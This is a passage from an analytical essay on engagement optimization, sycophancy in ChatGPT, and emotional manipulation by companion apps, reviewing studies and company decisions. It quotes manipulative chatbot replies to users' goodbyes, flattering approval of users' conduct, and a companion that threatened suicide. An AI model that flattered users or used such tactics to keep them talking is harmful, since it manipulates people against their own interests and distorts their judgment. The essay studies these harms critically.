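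In December, after Google had made rapid progress, Altman declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he told staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents, to improve ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues reported that his memo called for "better use of user signals". He believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals and could now benefit from the increase in engagement. The company chose to rely more on user feedback even though it knew by then that this feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. It could no longer say, as it could in April, that it had misjudged an unfamiliar risk.

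The pressure continued into 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI missed internal targets for weekly active users and revenue* (2026), ChatGPT had missed an internal goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, partly because Google's Gemini was growing so fast.

OpenAI tried to offer the warmth people missed in GPT-4o through newer models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company took this feedback into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm and choose a style such as "friendly". These settings let people ask for more warmth without OpenAI imposing it on everyone, but most users may never change them. When Turley discussed letting people choose among models, he expected about 90% to want the simple version. If the same is true of personality, the default still determines how ChatGPT behaves for most users.

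OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, as TechRadar reported. APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* points out that free users could not choose it. If one user in twenty could, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. That is still a small minority, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of daily users, so 0.1% is several hundred thousand people. One of them wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune, that other models merely say "I love you", while GPT-4o "made me feel it".

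Some business and education customers kept access to GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3. User feedback continued to influence GPT-4o's successors. According to OpenAI's release notes, GPT-5.3 Instant, another 2026 model, directly reflects feedback about tone, relevance and conversational flow.

In October 2026, OpenAI rebuilt its Model Spec around five values and dropped most of the rules about style, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The Spec now warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model should consider what a user might think after more reflection (that she might regret sending an angry email, for example) without treating its own guess as her decision. This gives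 weight to the forward-looking self that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

But the rules describe how OpenAI wants the model to behave, and training can produce something else. The rules in force in April 2025 already said that the assistant exists to help the user, "not flatter them", as Fortune noted at the time. Users still disagree about whether the problem has gone. In September 2026, some complained that ChatGPT's flattery was as bad as ever, while TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* came to a different conclusion based on five tests by one reporter, which isn't enough to settle the question.

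### Money, mistakes or user choice

The critic Zvi Mowshowitz wrote during the April episode that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement" (quoted in Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’*, 2025). This is largely right about the decision to release HH. OpenAI compared finished models partly by how often people returned, and it gave the result more weight than the advice of the team responsible for judging tone. Return visits therefore influenced ChatGPT's personality, whether or not anyone trained on them.

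The commercial explanation fits OpenAI's next actions less well. OpenAI withdrew HH within days and later replaced GPT-4o with a model that flattered less, at some risk to its popularity. A company that cared only about daily users would have done neither. Defenders of the commercial explanation can reply that widespread mockery is also bad for business, and that "Code Orange" came only two months after GPT-5. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the explanation harder to test, because it then predicts that OpenAI will flatter users unless doing so hurts its reputation.

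The lack of a sycophancy test, the apparently unexpected way the changes interacted, and the quick rollback are all consistent with HH being a training mistake. But a training mistake doesn't explain why OpenAI kept GG, which it knew was flattering, or why Altman asked for more use of user signals eight months later. By then OpenAI was deciding how much flattery to risk in return for engagement, which is a business decision even if engineers carry it out.

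People in the A/B test preferred HH, and some long-time GPT-4o users wanted that model back, but other users mocked HH. No single default could have pleased both groups, which favors adjustable personalities. However, a user who prefers HH's answers hasn't necessarily chosen flattery, because she may believe that ChatGPT's praise of her business idea is accurate.

OpenAI measured a preference for a flattering model, heard a warning from its own specialists, and released the model because of the measurement. We can't tell from this case how often the same thing happens at other companies. OpenAI is unusually well documented because it published an account of its error and dozens of employees talked to reporters. A competitor could have made the same choice with a model whose flattery was slightly less obvious, and outsiders might never have heard about it.

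### Leaderboards as advertising

Other companies compete publicly on some of the same signals. On LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors type a request, see answers from two models and pick the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Altman wrote in his code red memo that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena" (quoted in Tangermann, *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*).

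A small gain in likability can move a model up several places. Rankings of this kind usually use a scale on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. If a new tone lets a model win 55 of every 100 votes against an equally good rival, its lead is 400 × log₁₀(55/45), or about 35 points. If the leading models are ten points apart, it can pass three of them without becoming more accurate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that voters favor agreement in moral and personal disputes, so a company that trains hard for votes could make its model's relationship advice worse.

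In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on the leaderboard for its new Llama 4 Maverick model. The ranking had been earned by an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released. The experimental version wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customized for human preference, and the released version later ranked far lower. This shows that Meta was willing to tune a model to voters' taste to advertise it, but not that the model was sycophantic, since a chatty answer can still tell users they are wrong.

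Leaderboard votes and return visits also reward different behavior. A leaderboard voter judges one exchange and may never use the winning model again, so becoming someone's confidant doesn't help an assistant win votes, but it does help a company that wants daily users.

### Who pays for the assistant

Advertising undermines Turley's argument that OpenAI gains nothing from longer conversations, at least for users who see ads. OpenAI began testing ads on its free plan and on Go, a low-priced paid plan, while Plus and Pro users see none. According to OpenAI's help pages, advertisers can pay per view or per click, so more use gives OpenAI more chances to earn money.

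Suppose each reply costs the company 0.2 cents to produce. Twenty extra replies to a user who sees no ads cost 4 cents and bring in nothing. If an ad worth 2 cents appears after every fifth reply, those twenty replies bring in 8 cents and leave a profit of 4 cents. The numbers are invented, but they show how ads can turn a talkative free user from an expense into a source of income.

OpenAI has promised not to "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". According to a column published by Advisor Perspectives (2026), this promise is harder to keep than the company's other promises about advertising. The promise also doesn't cover how often people visit. Someone who opens ChatGPT for two minutes every morning spends little time in it but counts as a daily active user, so OpenAI could pursue more such visits without breaking its promise.

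Selling to businesses may weaken the incentive to flatter, since the customer is often an employer who wants finished work. A programmer also quickly finds out whether code runs, whatever the assistant said about it. This market has become very large. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, against about $40 billion for OpenAI, and called Anthropic's programming product, Claude Code, a leading tool for developers. An employer would have good reason to complain about an assistant that approved every bad design, but probably won't see the conversation in which an employee asks the same assistant whether his manager is treating him unfairly.

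Anthropic's classifier still flagged many of Claude's conversations about relationships for sycophancy, which suggests that having business customers doesn't remove the problem. A developer can also produce a flattering model without consumer revenue. OLMo 3, which scored highest of the three open models on ELEPHANT, comes from a nonprofit, the Allen Institute for AI, though it may have picked up some of its flattery from commercial models. There is also some evidence for the influence of customers. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, before it sold a chatbot to the public, while OpenAI still had none among its release tests three years later. But different research interests could explain that gap as well as different customers could.

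Companies' statements about their aims don't show which company gives engagement the most weight. OpenAI and Anthropic have explained how they think about return visits, while Meta's researchers described a signal they used in training.

Comparing the assistants themselves would be more useful, but the companies' own figures measure different things. OpenAI's "under 6%" comes from tests written to detect flattery, while Anthropic's 9% comes from real conversations in which people sought guidance. Independent studies that put the same questions to many models are better. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 17 companies' models is evidence against the idea that competition keeps making assistants more flattering, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues found large differences between models in how much a user profile increased inappropriate agreement. But both studies questioned the models directly,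 whereas people use these assistants through apps that add memory, a chosen personality and a system prompt. A fair comparison would have to include all three.

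## Engagement optimization and emotional manipulation in companion apps

People use ChatGPT to write code and plan holidays as well as to talk, so its daily use can rise for many reasons. Companion apps, which are chatbots sold mainly for friendship, romance or role play, are a simpler case. They sell conversation, so a company that wants more engagement has to change the conversation or the app around it. Chai Research, a companion app company, published a detailed account of how it did this.

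### Chai's 2023 experiment

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes an attempt to build chatbots that people would keep talking to. Chai's app offered chatbots that played friends, mentors or fictional characters. The underlying model was GPT-J, which is very small by today's standards. It was fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland.

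Paying people to compare replies is slow and expensive, so Chai labeled replies based on what users did. In the version of its rule that worked best, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. If a companion sent five replies and the user then stopped writing, the first three counted as engaging and the last two did not. Chai also counted a reply as not engaging if the user pressed a button to get a different one.

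The company then trained a reward model to predict these labels from a reply and the conversation before it, but left the chatbot itself unchanged. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

A user might tell a companion app that she has had an awful day and is going to bed. One possible reply is "Sleep well, I hope tomorrow is better". Another is "Wait, what happened? Tell me everything". People seldom send two more messages after the first kind of reply, so a reward model trained on whether they do would probably favor the second. Under this labeling, the end of every conversation counts as a failure, even if the user got what she wanted from it.

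Chai tested the system on its own users. Short A/B tests, usually twelve hours long, measured conversation length. A longer test followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days and measured retention, the share still using the chatbot on a given day. The table compares three reward models with a baseline that had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
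|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would have stayed without a reward model, a 30% increase means that 13% stayed with one.

The reward model that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. Avoiding replies that users rejected did more for retention, although it hardly lengthened conversations. Some of the improvement in retention may have come from better replies, since people ask for a new reply when the first is dull or makes no sense. Optimizing for engagement can remove real faults as well as encourage clinginess, and the two effects can't be separated using Chai's figures.

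The paper's abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest increase in its results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The 70% may combine separate tests. One reward model lengthened conversations by 51%, and choosing from 16 drafts instead of four added about 14%, which together would make about 71%.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk longer and come back are enjoying themselves. They didn't ask users whether they felt less lonely, slept worse or saw less of their friends. Nor did they report whether the winning replies were more flattering, needier or more sexual than the losing ones. They left conversations of more than 100 messages out of their averages because a few very long ones would have made the figures unstable; about one conversation in a thousand ran past 5,000 messages. That makes statistical sense, but it removes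 the heaviest use, where compulsion would be most likely to show up.

Chai planned to go further by using new conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn. Later researchers have examined the app only from outside, so they can't tell whether it did. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that by 2025 the app carried advertisements and sold premium features.

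Chai's rivals have also built engagement features into the screens around the chat. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) signed up for five popular companion apps, explored them and then bought subscriptions. They found manipulative interface design in all five, including Nomi, which had no games, levels or shop. Linky had daily tasks and slot-machine games. When a user closed a chat, HiWaifu showed a pop-up suggesting similar characters. Replika's companion kept a diary, which made it seem to go on living while the app was closed.

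### How companions respond to a goodbye

Unlike people watching a video feed, some chatbot users say goodbye, which lets the company know they are about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in about 12% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness companion, and 23% of those on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. In very long conversations the share could exceed half.

The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a companion and then send a goodbye such as "It's time for me to head out". They did this 200 times on each of six apps, and two people classified the 1,200 replies. The share that used emotional manipulation was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and 0% on Flourish. The usually quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette (2025),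 in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, that the team had expected far less manipulation.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them on people. In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie, which the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a prewritten farewell and received either a plain goodbye or a reply using one of the tactics, after which they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

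| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
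| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, since a reply could use more than one tactic.)

Every tactic kept people chatting longer than a plain goodbye did. The largest reported effect, a 14-fold increase in engagement, amounted to only about three messages and 80 seconds, because people who got a plain goodbye wrote almost nothing. Some of that increase was built into the tactic, since someone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to write back to ask for it. Still, 80 seconds at the end of every chat would add up for an app with millions of users.

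Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after a reply that hinted at something more to say. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words, but not why they spent more time, which fits short retorts such as "You can't stop me". Guilt explained none of the effects, perhaps because nobody had known Jessie for more than 15 minutes.

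Enjoyment didn't explain them either, and a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people supports this more directly. The hint raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left the expected pleasure of continuing at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the tactic doesn't need a long relationship, but the experiment doesn't show how someone would react after a year with the same companion.

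The best evidence that people wanted to leave is what they wrote. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to one of the tactics, and in 75% of them the person said again that they were going. Many did so politely, and one offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". That figure excludes everyone who left without replying. But Chai's 2023 rule would have counted the clingy reply as a success if the user wrote "no, I really do have to go" and then "bye!"

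People disliked companions that grabbed them by the arm or claimed to exist only for them, so a company that used those tactics might lose customers. The fear-of-missing-out message kept people longest, yet it made them no more likely to want to quit than a neutral ending did. Competition may therefore discourage the crudest tactics but not the most effective one. De Freitas (2026), in a talk also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, added that people who notice the manipulative intent are less likely to stay out of curiosity. That gives users some defense, but it also gives companies a reason to prefer tactics that are hard to notice.

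These experiments involved paid volunteers and a single conversation, so they provide little evidence about lonely users who depend on a companion, or about the severe harms alleged in lawsuits against some of the companies.

### Designed, learned or copied

A companion app might respond clingily to a user's goodbye for several reasons. A developer might have instructed it to keep users talking. Training or selection on engagement might favor replies that delay the user's exit, even if no one asked for such replies. The model might also be imitating lovers in novels and films, who often beg each other to stay. De Freitas and colleagues leave open what causes the behavior.

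Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, conclude that companion apps "are designed to hold onto users tightly". They interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults, and most of them also shared parts of their chats. Companions proposed marriage, demanded proof of love and picked fights. These accounts can't establish what the companies intended.

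In the most disturbing case, a woman tried to break up with her companion on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself. Another user had created the companion and based it on a book character with a mental illness, so the model may have been playing the part as written. The case is therefore poor evidence that anyone optimized for such threats, though that doesn't excuse the company, which could have blocked them whatever their source.

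Another woman's companion would act angry and block her. She used up her free daily messages trying to win him back, then had to pay for more. The company designed the message limit, but it is not known whether the company also encouraged the quarrels or only profited from them.

Some of the chatbots weren't companion products. One man who was using ChatGPT as a girlfriend complained that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. It seems unlikely that anyone at OpenAI instructed it to say this. The reply could have come from imitation, especially if he had asked for a girlfriend's personality, or from training on users' reactions.

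Flourish showed no clinginess, so the behavior does not come automatically with a language model. But Flourish differs from the other apps in several ways, any of which might matter. It focuses on mental health, it is a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), and it sold no premium features at the time. Its instructions to the model might also matter.

User-written characters can't be the whole explanation either. They are common on PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates, but Replika provides a single companion of its own and still used the tactics in 31% of its replies. Engagement training doesn't easily explain Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps even though it had openly optimized for longer conversations. Chai may have changed its methods by 2025, or its reward model may never have learned much about farewells.

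Learning from engagement is at least a plausible route. Williams and colleagues' simulated users, described earlier, taught an assistant to manipulate some of them within a few rounds of training. A better test would use the apps' own models:

- The instructions and character descriptions sent to the model would show whether anyone had asked for clinginess.
- If the same character begged users to stay only after the company had trained the model on engagement, the model must have learned it there. If it begged just as often before, imitation would be more likely.
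- Records of A/B tests would show whether staff saw that clingy versions kept people longer, and what they did about it.

Outsiders could already run a version of the second test on Chai's old system, because the company released its models, code and anonymized conversations. They could give its reward model pairs of farewells, one gracious and one clingy, and see which scores higher. That would show what the system had learned from Chai's users in 2023, though not what any app does today.

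Even if the behavior began as imitation, a company can be responsible for keeping it. For example, a model might learn to plead from novels, and the company might then choose that model because its conversations last longer.

### Comfort for lonely people

Companion companies can reasonably reply that many of their users are lonely, and that a chatbot available at three in the morning is better than nobody. The best support for this comes from an earlier project led by De Freitas, who also studied the farewells. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that a single session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos.

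They then ran a week-long trial in which people talked to a companion every day. According to the usability site UX Tigers, 560 people were in the companion group and 362 in the control. The companion reduced loneliness consistently over the week. In a further experiment, the benefit depended mainly on whether people felt heard. This meant that their words seemed to be received with attention, empathy and respect, which doesn't require the companion to agree with them.

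But the trial lasted only a week, and its companion was a research chatbot whose developers had no reason to keep people talking. The trial is therefore better evidence that a kind chatbot can comfort people than that commercial companion apps do so for long.

Longer trials have been less encouraging. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in the health of their social lives. The trial also gave little support to the claim that companions are addictive. Four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). However,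 the participants who used Replika were assigned it and hadn't sought out a companion, so they may have been less likely than typical users to get attached.

Another trial suggests that a chatbot can help in the moment without making people less lonely. UBC News's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how researchers assigned 296 new university students to spend two weeks texting a student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Sam improved students' mood compared with journaling but was no better at reducing loneliness. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

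Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return support when texting a person. The researchers think that caring for someone else may help people feel less alone. If so, a companion that claims to need its user could seem to give them someone to care for, which would help explain why such claims work. The trial's senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, cautioned that students have plenty of chances to meet others, and that companions might do more for isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

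*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports the largest trial of how an AI's warmth affects people over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make five versions, from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

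Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. People with a relationship-seeking version felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness increased mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Yet four weeks of conversation did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, the distinction Jun and colleagues drew for food. A company that chose its companion's personality from first-week ratings would overestimate how much people would like it a month later.

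The effects were modest, and moderately warm versions were better liked and more habit-forming than the most intense one. The participants were a cross-section of British adults, so the results don't rule out large benefits for some very lonely people.

Even if they do, that wouldn't justify pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye. A companion app can talk with someone all evening and then accept her goodbye, as Flourish did in the audit. To find out how much this pressure harms lonely users, researchers would need a commercial app to give some of them plain goodbyes and others the usual ones for several months. They could then compare how lonely the two groups were and how often they saw other people.

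## Are people harmed by assistants they prefer?

The companion-app trials mostly compared warm chatbots with colder ones or with some other activity. Flattery is different from warmth, because even a curt assistant can tell people they are right. Experiments show that a flattering assistant changes how people judge their own conduct immediately after a conversation, and that many people prefer such an assistant. The evidence of lasting harm is weaker, and nobody knows how many of the most serious reported cases flattery caused.

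### Approval from 11 models

In their *Science* study, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models approved of something a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered.
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose top comment told the writer that they had.
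- 6,560 statements that mention a possibly harmful action, such as faking a supervisor's signature.

The models approved in 51% of cases in the second set and 47% in the third. These figures are worrying, but they don't measure a gap between models and people. The human rate for the second set is zero only because the researchers selected the posts that way, and the third set had no human answers.

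The best-known result, that models approved "49% more often than humans", depends mainly on the first set. The results table in Cheng and colleagues' preprint shows that the 49% is a gap in percentage points, although the wording suggests a relative difference. Human advisers approved in 39% of their answers and the models in 77% to 94%, with an average of 87%, so the models approved more than twice as often as people did.

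However, these rates leave out answers that took no clear side, which made up 57–86% of the models' answers and 68% of the human ones. Suppose a user wants to skip her sister's wedding and asks how to word the message. An assistant that drafts it hasn't explicitly approved, so its answer is left out. If we include every answer, the preprint's counts imply that people explicitly approved about 12% of the time and models about 25%. Models still approved about twice as often, but the gap shrinks to 13 points, and two of the smaller models approved about as rarely as people did.

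The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer models may approve more or less often.

### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, meaning they published their plans before collecting data. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read an AI's reply. In one dilemma, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law had a miscarriage. The reply either approved of what he did or told him he was wrong. In the third experiment, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI for eight rounds.

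The table shows how the approving AI, compared with the disapproving one, changed people's ratings on seven-point scales. Making amends included apologizing, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behavior.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
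| Imagined dilemma, with a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those whose AI had disapproved apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose AI had approved. In the live chats, people trusted the approving AI 8–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

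Neither a warm tone nor the label on the reply changed how people judged the quarrel. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

The main weakness is that the researchers compared the approving AI with one instructed to treat the user's behavior as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the results combine the effect of approval with the effect of a scolding. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and the researchers sought out quarrels in which either side might have a good case. The disapproving AI could therefore have made a user ready to apologize to a friend who had blamed her unfairly.

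The approving AI was more realistic, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 approved at similar rates when the researchers gave them the same conversations. But people answered the questions immediately after brief exposure to the AI's responses. The first experiment took about 12 minutes and the live one about 20, including the questionnaires. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do and didn't check a week later whether anyone had apologized.

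### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng, addressed both problems in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They compared a flattering AI with a neutral one that set out several points of view without taking a side, and followed people for three weeks.

They also tested the neutral AI in a separate experiment, in which 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. The flattering AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than the neutral one did. Some of the effect in *Science* may therefore have come from the disapproving AI making people more contrite. But the two teams asked different questions, so this doesn't rule out that flattery affects willingness to apologize.

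For the longer trial, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 American adults and analyzed results from 1,364. They assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to a control group that used no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

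The study had four main outcomes, chosen in advance. Three did not differ significantly between the flattering and neutral groups: how well people felt others understood them, how open they were to being wrong, and how favorably they compared themselves with the average person. On the fourth, people usually said they would rather take a problem to friends and family than to the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, among those with the flattering AI.

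People in the flattering group were also less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 for the neutral group, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, the average person in the flattering group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people, and their mood did not differ.

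Ibrahim and colleagues think flattery raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People who used the neutral AI felt noticeably better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. With the flattering AI, this gap nearly disappeared, and the narrower gap was statistically associated with lower social satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary the gap directly, and they had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. I would want a second trial to reproduce the result before treating it as established.

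Even if the result holds, a fifth of a point is a small loss for any one person. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small losses add up across hundreds of millions of users. But the trial may overstate how much an ordinary company could achieve by reducing flattery. Its neutral AI used a second step to remove remaining praise or validation, so it was probably more reserved than most products. The trial also used topics chosen to bring out the effects of bad approval.

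### A month with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked papers on emotional well-being in March and April 2025. In one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed users and used software to classify more than 3 million conversations.

Of the survey's 4,076 responses, 1,743 came from especially heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Only a minority of either group called ChatGPT a friend, but the heavy users were slightly more likely to do so and to say that changes in its voice or personality would upset them. People chose whether to answer the survey, and it couldn't show whether ChatGPT had changed how they felt. The software analysis showed that most users rarely had emotional conversations, while a few had them more than half the time. If emotional use does cause harm, an average across all users could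 easily hide it.

In the second paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a trial in which they asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

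News reports often focused on the finding that heavy users were lonelier. That finding did not come from random assignment.

| Comparison | Random assignment? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Yes | Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent on ChatGPT, after adjusting for time spent |
| Personal topics or a free choice | Yes | People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent, after the same adjustment |
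| More or less time per day | No | Those who spent more time were lonelier, socialized less and were more dependent |
| End of the month or the start | No | People were slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less |
| ChatGPT or no chatbot | Not tested | – |

The correlation with heavy use has at least two possible explanations. Long conversations could make people lonely, or lonely people could have longer conversations. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but this doesn't account for what happened during the month. Someone whose partner left in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, even if the conversations helped her.

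The results for voice and topic should also be read with caution. People assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned text, and because assignment was random, this difference is clearly an effect of the voice. But adjusting for time means comparing voice and text users who spent equally long with ChatGPT, and those may be different kinds of people. Someone who types to it for ten minutes a day may be more attached to it than someone who speaks to it for ten minutes. The effects on loneliness were also tiny, at no more than 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

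The trial also provides little evidence about flattery, because its versions were not designed to differ in how readily they agreed with users. The results are a reason to pay attention to heavy users, but they do not show that flattery made those users lonely.

### Other studies lasting weeks

Kirk and colleagues varied warmth instead of agreement in a four-week trial, and found no overall effect on psychological or social health. They also looked at how individuals changed, and found that about 23% liked their AI less over time but felt sadder when conversations ended. They treat this pattern as a possible early sign of dependency. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed it.

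People assigned to talk about emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to talk about politics. But they did no worse than people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, and the politics group did better than those people. The difference may therefore reflect a benefit from discussing politics more than any harm from discussing feelings. Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

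Some results conflict with the fear that chatbots replace human contact. In Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial, people who used Replika reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks than people who played word games. The chatbot may have encouraged them to be sociable, or it may have left them wanting a connection it couldn't provide.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who already used social chatbots and chose to keep using them. It found that neither intensity of use nor use for companionship predicted later well-being after adjusting for earlier well-being. The study's title nevertheless links companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people. This indirect link is hard to interpret without random assignment, since people may turn to a chatbot because they have already lost touch with friends.

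Advice can also do damage without affecting mood. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. This reluctance offers some protection against an assistant that approves of everything without explanation, but less against one that can argue well for whatever the user already wants to do.

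### People in crisis

The most serious reported harms are much rarer than a slight fall in social satisfaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

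Neither source shows how many cases flattery caused. The reporters collected the cases they could find, so the true number may be far higher. A transcript can show that ChatGPT endorsed a delusion, and the endorsement may well have made things worse, but it can't show whether the same person would have stayed well with a franker assistant or with none.

OpenAI's figures include everyone who shows signs of a problem, whatever the cause. If 0.07% of people who never use a chatbot also show these signs in a typical week, ChatGPT might have caused none of the cases. If the share among non-users is half as large, ChatGPT might have caused up to half of them, or people who are already unwell might be more likely to use it. Detection errors also matter when the signs are this rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%. Attachment to an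 assistant isn't necessarily a result of sycophancy either, since a person can become attached to one that often disagrees with her because it is kind or remembers her.

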